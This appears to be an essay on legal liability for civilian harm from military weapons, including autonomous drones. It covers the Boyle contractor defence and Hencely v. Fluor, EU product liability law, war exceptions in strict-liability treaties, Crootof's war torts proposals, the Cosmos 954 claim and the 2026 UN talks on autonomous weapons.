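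The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) held, by five votes to four, that federal law overrides state law on design defects in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

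The first two conditions limit the defence to features that a government officer considered. The third removes a manufacturer's incentive to hide risks. The court reasoned that nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, and that suits against contractors would undermine this protection. As the Fifth Circuit (1993) summarises it, contractors would pass the cost of judgments on to the United States if they could be sued.

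Justice Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had failed to get such a rule from Congress and that the judges had made it for them. The argument about cost is also questionable, because if a weapon's price included the cost of the accidents it causes, the army would have a reason to buy a safer one. Strict liability should work the same way in civilian markets.

### The battlefield bar and its end

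*Boyle* concerned a training flight. In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit protected the makers of Aegis on a broader ground. It held that in wartime neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to the people against whom the armed forces direct force. The court did not ask whether the Navy had approved the feature that the relatives blamed. It noted only that the reasoning would be different if the crew had known the plane was civilian, since the makers' negligence would then have played no part in the decision to fire.

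The federal appeals court in Washington extended the protection to services in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009). Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison sued two companies, Titan and CACI, alleging that their interpreters and interrogators had abused them. The court dismissed the claims by two votes to one. It held that if the military integrated a contractor into combatant activities and kept command authority over those activities, nobody could sue over what the contractor did in them, even if it had broken the military's own rules. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor from the consequences of violating federal policy.

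Garland's view prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up there, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found the contractor Fluor primarily responsible because it had left Nayeb unsupervised and let him check out tools he used to make the bomb. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit under a rule taken from *Saleh*.

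The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025 and ruled for Hencely, six to three, on 22 April 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed it "to do the very thing" in dispute. Nobody had ordered Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas illustrated the rule with an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also install a safety feature that state law requires, so there is no conflict.

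According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the Supreme Court's ruling displaced the *Saleh* test and a similar one in the Third Circuit. A contractor who carries out an order is still protected, so an interrogator who used an Army-approved technique could plead the defence, but one who broke the Army's rules no longer can.

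The ruling also casts doubt on the part of *Koohi* that protected the makers of Aegis. The claim against the government still fails, but a court would now have to ask whether the alleged fault in the system resulted from the Navy's own decision. Manufacturers could still argue that, whatever federal law allows, they owe people in a combat zone no duty of care under ordinary negligence law. The Supreme Court did not address that argument, which is much stronger against enemy soldiers than against passengers on an airliner.

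Justice Alito's dissent identifies the main practical problem. Fluor intended to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might have to judge wartime decisions, hear officers testify and see sensitive documents. A drone's manufacturer would similarly blame the army for loading old terrain images or flying outside the approved limits. Even after *Hencely*, the government can still withhold such evidence as a state secret, and that can end a case. Partly on this ground, a federal judge in California in 1993 dismissed a suit against Hughes Aircraft by the families of Marines killed in the Gulf War by a Maverick missile fired from an American aircraft.

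Two other rulings of 2026 affect the value of a claim. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, the Supreme Court held that following government directives is a defence to liability but does not give immunity from suit, according to Manfredi (2026), *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*. A contractor who loses on that point must therefore go through the trial before appealing, which makes a settlement more attractive. *Cisco Systems v. Doe* hurts foreign victims because it ended a range of human rights suits in American courts, according to Dodge (2026), *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute*. Three former Abu Ghraib detainees had used the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 to win a $42 million verdict against CACI in November 2024. A foreign family would now have to rely on ordinary tort law, perhaps that of the country where the strike took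 place.

### Whether a government can approve what training produces

An officer can see from an engineer's drawing which way an escape hatch opens, but no drawing shows how software that learns from examples will behave. Its behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that training has adjusted, and nobody can tell from those numbers that a drone will confuse a water tank with a fuel tank.

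The first two conditions of *Boyle* exist to ensure that the design feature "was considered by a Government officer", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court. An officer who approves a file of numbers has not considered how the drone treats water tanks. In one sense the file is an extremely precise specification, because its settings are fixed once training stops and every drone carries an identical copy. But if an army's approval of that exact file were enough, the manufacturer would always satisfy both conditions.

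The manufacturer's protection therefore depends on what the army learned from testing. Appeals courts have accepted a purchase made with knowledge of a defect as approval. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a cable in the escape capsule of an F-111 bomber had corroded, and the court protected the manufacturer because the Air Force had ordered more of the cables after learning of the problem. An army makes the same sort of choice if it buys drones after reading in a test report that they mistake one water tank in fifty for a fuel tank.

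| What the army approved | Can the manufacturer use the defence if the drone attacks a water tank? |
|---|---|
| Only a result, such as 98 per cent accuracy | Probably not, because the army was silent about how to achieve it, as with the air conditioner |
| The finished software, after tests that revealed the confusion | Probably yes |
| The finished software, after tests that missed the confusion | Doubtful, because no officer considered it |
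| An earlier version, which the company has since retrained | Probably not, because the drone no longer conforms to what the army approved |

Manufacturers will contest the third row. *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, argues that *Hencely* describes *Boyle* too narrowly, since the defence also covers specifications that the government only reviewed and approved. On that view, an army that set the test programme, accepted the results and knew some errors would remain has also exercised its discretion over those errors. This seems to stretch approval too far, because every buyer of recognition software knows that it makes mistakes, and this general knowledge would protect manufacturers from nearly every claim.

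The requirement to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its software on rooftops has nothing to report from there. This gives suppliers a reason not to test. Kwik's model shows that criminal law gives commanders a similar reason to avoid investigating. The army can counter the supplier's incentive by requiring rooftop tests in the contract.

The defence also has an odd result when everyone behaves well. If the manufacturer finds a fault and reports it, and the army knowingly accepts the risk, *Boyle* protects the manufacturer and the combatant activities exception protects the army. A family therefore cannot sue anyone over the error that the authorities understood best. Protecting the manufacturer is defensible, since the army made the decision, but the result would be easier to justify if the army then had to pay.

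If the defence fails, a claimant still has to prove a defect. In states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, the claimant will often be unable to provide it if no test could have found the fault.

### What European law excludes

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The new product liability directive, however, has no exclusion for military products, so it covers a drone that a German company sells to an army like any other product.

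The exclusion from the AI Act still affects a claim under the directive, because it leaves fewer mandatory safety rules whose breach would trigger the presumption of defect. The EU's machinery legislation exempts weapons too. It is also uncertain how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon designed to explode. It seems reasonable to expect that it will not attack homes, but a manufacturer would reply that armies accept some risk of that in every attack.

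Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can plead that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. An army's order in a purchase contract is probably not a legal requirement, which would leave European manufacturers without the protection *Boyle* gives American ones, though this seems untested. A claimant would also have to persuade the court that the directive applies, because European courts may have to apply another country's law to a death abroad. No European court is known to have ordered an arms maker to compensate civilians under product liability rules for a wartime strike.

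The families from Zaporizhzhia could not realistically collect from the Russian makers of the drone. They could sue Nvidia, but nothing suggests that its minicomputer was defective, and the supplier of a sound general-purpose component is not normally liable for what someone else builds with it. In December 2025, other Ukrainian victims sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had negligently allowed their chips to reach Russian weapons. That claim depends on how the companies controlled their sales, so they cannot defeat it by showing that the chips worked properly.

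### Acts of war in strict-liability treaties

Several treaties impose strict liability for dangerous civilian activities, and most make an exception for war. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for nuclear damage without proof of fault, but not if armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection directly caused the accident. The 1992 convention on oil pollution excuses a shipowner whose oil spills because of an act of war. The Rome Convention of 1952, on damage that foreign aircraft do to people on the ground, does not cover military aircraft, and it excuses the operator of a civilian aircraft if the damage is a direct consequence of armed conflict.

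These exceptions are too narrow to show that states consider strict liability unsuitable for war. If a Russian missile caused a leak at a Ukrainian nuclear plant, the convention would excuse the plant's operator, who could neither prevent the attack nor easily insure against it. It would not excuse Russia, whose responsibility would depend on other rules. An army that launches its own drone differs from the plant's operator because it chose to create the danger.

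The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is the best treaty model for drones, and it has no exception for war. It requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the state was. States could accept this rule more easily than a similar one for drones because satellites rarely fall on anyone, whereas armies expect to use drones by the thousand.

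### Voluntary payments

Families who cannot sue sometimes receive money. The US Foreign Claims Act lets the armed forces compensate foreigners for accidents such as road collisions, but not for harm from combat. For combat deaths the Pentagon may make *ex gratia* payments, but families cannot demand one or appeal against a refusal. In Iraq and Afghanistan these payments were typically a few thousand dollars. Since 2020 Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for them, on conditions that include the recipient being friendly to the United States. The Pentagon paid nothing under that authority in 2020. In March 2025 it moved to close the office and the research centre it had set up to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better.

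In the Netherlands, compensation has depended heavily on the government's choices. The government calls the Hawija strike lawful, and in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister states the general principle that a country is responsible but not liable after a legitimate act of war. The government has spent almost €4.5 million on two projects for the town and promised about €10 million more, but has paid no individual victims. Parliament passed a motion asking it to examine whether it could pay them. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), the defence minister, refused on 31 August, arguing that individual payments would create an expectation of payment after every future lawful strike. She added that, so many years later, it would be almost impossible to establish who had suffered what damage and to exclude supporters of Islamic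 State.

The argument about expectations is weak, because the Netherlands did pay individuals in Afghanistan. She said those payments were different because the Afghan mission was one of reconstruction, but that can hardly matter to a bereaved parent. The practical difficulty is real, but it grew because nobody collected the evidence in 2015.

The Dutch government pays compensation when it accepts that it made a mistake. In *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm for the bereaved families, reports that in March 2026 the Dutch defence ministry apologised for killing seven civilians in a university complex and offered to compensate their relatives. Dutch pilots had bombed the complex because American intelligence wrongly identified it as an Islamic State site. Just Security praises the ministry's investigation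 for its site visits and witness interviews, which American inquiries have rarely included. In September 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul and killed four of his relatives. He refused the $15,000 the United States offered him. The Netherlands later paid him a sum that Dutch media put at about €1 million.

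## Proposals to make states and makers pay without proof of fault

Bereaved families who cannot sue depend on a government's willingness to pay them. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes requiring governments to pay for certain harms, which she calls "war torts" after tort law, the branch of civil law under which people pay for injuries they wrongly cause.

### War torts in 2016

In her 2016 article, Crootof defined a war tort as a serious violation of IHL that gives rise to state responsibility. She chose the name to echo "war crime", and one killing can be both. If a colonel sends drones to kill the people in a market, he commits a war crime and his state commits a war tort. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, the state has still committed a war tort, but nobody has committed a war crime. Crootof admitted that "serious" is a vague standard and expected state practice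 to define it over time.

Under Crootof's proposal, the state that fields the weapon would pay the victims. She preferred this to suing soldiers because the state controls the weapon's design and use and can afford to pay. The state also decides how many such weapons to buy, so making it pay might discourage overuse. The payment would be the reparation that a state already owes for a wrongful act.

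Crootof proposed a new standard, strict liability, for autonomous weapons, though she thought it might not suit every war tort. She argued that a claimant could hardly ever trace a death to one person's carelessness, and that some danger remains however careful everyone is. Strict liability would also give states a reason to protect their weapons against hackers. A state's only defence would be contributory negligence, for which it would have to prove that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

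Crootof suggested a treaty that would create a special tribunal to hear claims. Governments may avoid suing each other for political reasons, and victims rarely have the money to sue a state. Independent officials, whom she called International Representative Plaintiffs, would therefore bring cases for victims. They would choose their cases much like prosecutors, though states and individuals could petition them. The treaty could also require its members to let victims sue in national courts, which might mean waiving state immunity.

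The definition of a war tort does not fit well with strict liability. When a properly tested and properly launched drone makes an unforeseeable error, the army may have broken no rule of IHL, and without a violation there is no war tort, however strict the liability. Crootof's answer was that the law should attribute the weapon's actions to the state, whether one compares the weapon to a gun or to a soldier. But an act attributed to the state may still have broken no rule. Her first proposal would therefore spare families from proving carelessness, but it would not clearly cover deaths caused by unforeseeable errors, where families most need that help.

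### The wider proposal of 2022

Crootof removed this difficulty in a second article in 2022, which proposed that states pay for lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whatever weapon they used. She now described the accountability gap as built into the law of war, under which civilians have no individual remedy and nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm.

The idea dates back at least to the 1990s, when Michael Reisman, an international lawyer at Yale, argued that the term "collateral damage" may protect an attacker from criminal responsibility. In a passage Crootof quotes, he added that it should not remove "a civil obligation to compensate, directly and promptly".

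| | 2016 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, reckless or careless attack on civilians with an autonomous weapon | State pays | State pays |
| Unforeseeable error by an autonomous weapon | State pays only if the error counts as a violation of IHL | State pays |
| Expected civilian deaths in a lawful attack | No payment | State pays |
| What the family must prove about the weapon | That it was autonomous, to benefit from strict liability | Only that the state's armed forces used it |

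The last row could matter a lot in practice. The public took seven weeks to learn that the Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous. Under the 2016 version, Russia could make claims harder by encrypting the next drone's software. Under the 2022 version, the families would have to prove that a Russian drone killed their relatives, which is much easier.

### Cosmos 954 and the Space Liability Convention

The Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" only for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For a collision in orbit, Article III requires proof of fault. Both parties to an orbital collision chose to take part in a risky activity, while people on the ground did not. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would require proof of fault for harm to soldiers but not for harm to civilians.

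The convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. The victims' state presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and does not have to try the launching state's courts first. If the two states do not settle within a year of the claim, either can demand a commission of three members. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman can then decide the case alone. The award is a recommendation unless the parties have agreed to be bound by it.

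The only known formal claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across about 124,000 square kilometres of thinly populated land. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Canadian and American teams searched until October. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the time limit expired.

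| | Canada's costs (C$) | Canada's claim (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| Search and recovery, January to April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| Search and recovery, April to October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |
| Soviet payment, April 1981 | | 3,000,000.00 |

Canada claimed only expenses it would not otherwise have had. The Soviet Union paid about half the claim, or just over a fifth of the full cost, and did not admit liability. The two governments never set up a commission.

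Canada did not have to show why the satellite fell or whether Soviet engineers had been careless, and it could hardly have found out. However, the two sides could dispute whether searching empty land for debris counted as "damage" under the convention, and that uncertainty probably lowered the settlement. A civilian's death would clearly count as damage. The case is less encouraging about payment. The two states were at peace and the Soviet Union could easily afford the claim, yet Canada recovered only half of it after three years of diplomacy.

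### Whether payment puts a price on killing

A state that can pay for civilian deaths may come to treat payment as the cost of attacking. This objection is strongest against the 2022 version, because a state would pay in the same way for a lawful strike as for a massacre.

Crootof replies that tort law works alongside criminal law. A payment would not protect a commander from prosecution, just as a driver's insurance does not protect him from a manslaughter charge. The argument that payment would make killing too cheap is also hard to sustain when many families now receive nothing.

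The amount determines whether payment changes what armies do. If an army launched 10,000 autonomous drones and one in 500 killed a civilian by mistake, 20 people would die. At $300,000 for each death, the sum Iran received for wage earners on Flight 655, the army would owe $6 million. A test programme that cost $2 million and halved the errors would save $3 million in payments, so the army would have a financial reason to run it. At the $5,000 that Germany paid many families after Kunduz, halving the errors would save only $50,000, so the payments would look very much like a fee and give the army no financial reason to run the tests.

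Strict liability can also let states avoid explaining their attacks, a problem that Crootof's argument does not remove. If a family does not have to prove why a drone attacked, the state may prefer to pay quickly and keep its files secret. Requiring tribunals to state whether each attack was lawful, even when the answer did not affect the payment, could prevent this.

Crootof expects states to welcome separating payment from blame. She points out that the United States was willing to pay over Flight 655 but not to admit fault, and that Germans resented the "war guilt" clause of the Treaty of Versailles, which she thinks would have caused less anger if it had clearly assigned civil liability. The Soviet payment to Canada fits this pattern. But most of her evidence comes from payments that states could refuse. She also cites the 1951 agreement on NATO forces stationed in allied countries, which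 lets injured civilians claim compensation, but its Article XV excludes war damage from the claims system.

### Whether liability would discourage precise weapons

If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, it could push armies towards weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose an artillery attack on a depot would lawfully kill ten civilians, while autonomous drones would destroy the same depot and kill four by mistake. Under the 2016 version, the army might have to pay for the four but would owe nothing for the ten. Its lawyers would have a financial reason to recommend artillery.

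The 2022 version largely avoids this because the army would pay for civilian deaths from either weapon, and the drones would cost it less. Crootof also wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons might eventually comply with the law better than soldiers, which is a good reason not to put a special charge on them. If states will accept liability for only one kind of weapon, they could at least make an army pay only when the drone killed more people than the alternative would have. That would bring back much of the expert argument that strict liability is meant to avoid.

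### The burden on defenders

An army defending its own cities operates mostly above its own people. If Ukraine had to pay for every Ukrainian its interceptors killed by mistake, it would pay even more for a war it did not start. The Space Liability Convention avoids a similar problem by excluding the launching state's own nationals, but the same exclusion in a war torts treaty would leave those families without a claim. The UN's method for Kuwait, which made the aggressor pay for damage from both sides' military operations, is fairer. However, it requires an authority to decide who the aggressor was, and the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to impose such broad liability.

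Making attackers pay might also reward an enemy for hiding among civilians. Under Article VI of the Space Liability Convention, a launching state owes less to the extent that the claimant state, or the people it represents, contributed to the damage through gross negligence or intent. Applied to war, this rule would reduce civilians' compensation because their government put a missile launcher beside their homes. Crootof's defence is better for them because it concerns only the victim's own choices, and a family that stays at home has hardly assumed an unreasonable risk. The attacker could pay the family and then claim the money from the state that used them as shields.

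Under either version, a state fighting rebel groups would have to compensate the civilians it harmed, while the rebels would owe nothing. Governments that fight such wars will probably resist both versions for this reason, although the imbalance has little bearing on whether the victims deserve payment.

### The lack of a forum

In 2016 Crootof counted 72 of 193 UN members that accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She argued that states might accept a tribunal limited to one kind of claim, since it would not expose them to other suits. One country could also act alone by letting victims sue under its own law, but state immunity would bar most suits against foreign governments. She mentioned the Alien Tort Statute as a possible route against individuals, but it has since become much less useful.

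A treaty modelled on the space convention seems easier to achieve than a permanent court. Each member would agree in advance that a commission could hear claims, even if its awards were only recommendations. A recommendation would not compel payment, but it would produce a public finding and an amount, which could help the victims' state in later negotiations. Russia would have to join before the treaty could help anyone in Zaporizhzhia.

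### Making the companies pay

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that companies should be liable. Companies train the software and may be the first to learn how it fails, which is a good reason to make them bear some of the cost. A private company also cannot usually claim state immunity, so a victim's family might collect from the company's assets abroad when no court would hear a claim against the state.

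Crootof instead suggested that the state could answer for everyone who designed, made, programmed or launched the weapon, as if they were partners in one enterprise. The family would then need to sue only the state, which could recover money from the manufacturer under the purchase contract. British law on automated cars similarly lets the victim claim from one party, which can then recover money from others. Crootof's approach would also correct the odd result under *Boyle*, because the army would have to pay even for a fault it had knowingly accepted.

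This seems the better arrangement when the state cooperates. Direct claims against companies are most valuable when the state does not, but they would affect the two sides of a war very unevenly. A German company that supplies drones to Ukraine has assets that a court can reach. A Russian manufacturer may have nothing abroad for a family to seize. Company liability without state liability could therefore cost a defender's suppliers much more than an aggressor's.

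### What states agreed in September 2026

No government has formally proposed war torts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), which contains the GGE text, a set of elements for a possible instrument.

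The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had five clauses on accountability. Delegations argued over them until the last week, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a partial transcript of the debate.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Force | Positions in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| States, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible under applicable law, because responsibility cannot pass to machines | States a principle | Mozambique said that autonomy should not create a gap in accountability |
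| States ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command | "Must" | Ukraine wanted the clause to refer expressly to the *use* of weapons |
| States provide understandable controls, instructions and training | "Should" | Britain supported an American change about excessive trust in automation |
| States prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction | "Must" | Ukraine said the duty was already customary law |
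| States have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL, and to act on them | "Must" | Peru could accept dropping "internal"; Mozambique wanted each state to choose its own mechanism |

The fifth clause could do the most for accountability, because a duty to investigate would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant that Kwik identified. But an internal investigation can be done without telling the family anything, so Peru's flexibility on that one word mattered more than it seems. In March, when the text was still a draft, Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty, had argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability has a more basic requirement, which is that people have meaningful control over the weapon.

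None of the five clauses gives victims a right to compensation or makes manufacturers liable. The first refers to responsibility under "applicable international law", so it gives a family no claim that they don't already have under existing law. A week later, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted elements as covering responsibility and accountability, human control and the reduction of risks, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. He did not mention compensation or makers' liability.

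The GGE text does not bind anyone by itself. The group's mandate was to write it "without prejudging its nature", and the final report only recommends that states endorse it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said hours before the adoption that all paragraphs using "must", including 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42, reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as those obligations already bind it. She added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which a claimant would want to see.

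The December draft said states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. By September, according to the Turkish statement, paragraph 37 on legal reviews used "must". The change made little legal difference, because states that have joined Additional Protocol I already had that duty under Article 36, and Turkey, which has not joined, said it accepted the wording only as a technical reference. The stronger verb may still help those who argue that reviews are becoming customary law, as Ukraine did in the final week.

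Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report understated the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Which weapons a liability rule would cover

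The group also changed its description of an autonomous weapon, which would matter if states based liability on that description. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the adopted version, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with fatal results and without intervention by a human operator. The December draft had required a "functionally integrated" combination.

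The description is broad because, according to the chair, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. An air defence system that can fire by itself would apparently qualify even while its crew approved every shot. A strict liability rule using this description might therefore have covered the *Vincennes*, although its captain decided to fire at Flight 655.

The text also seems to exclude weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets". The chair's example was a particular formation that the attackers had identified, which he distinguished from a category of targets within which the system chooses. The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify. Its operators picked one petrol station, so Russia could call the tanks there a specific group. Ukraine could say that the operators supplied only a category, propane tanks, and left the choice to the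 software. Under the 2022 version of war torts, the families would not need to win this argument.

The loose phrase "operating together" creates another difficulty for companies. EJIL:Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, a different component may find the target each time, so people cannot always tell in advance which components form the weapon. A rule that made the weapon's manufacturers pay would have to specify whether they include the supplier of a distant radar.

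### The decision of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), they had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

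The CCW works by consensus, so the majority could not decide the matter. On 21 November the conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist reports that states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the group has drafted it and made a recommendation.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it can block proposals it opposes.

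The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, which counts 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument, called the mandate diluted. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. The mandate to draft an instrument is somewhat better, but the states most opposed to a treaty can still insist that the result be voluntary.

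If the group does consider payment to victims, the CCW's Protocol V of 2003, on unexploded bombs and shells left behind after a war, offers a modest precedent. A state that fired them into territory it does not control must, where feasible, provide money or other help to clear them, and parties in a position to do so must assist the victims. Neither duty depends on proof that anyone broke the law. "Where feasible" and "in a position to do so" leave states plenty of room to refuse, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all accepted these terms.
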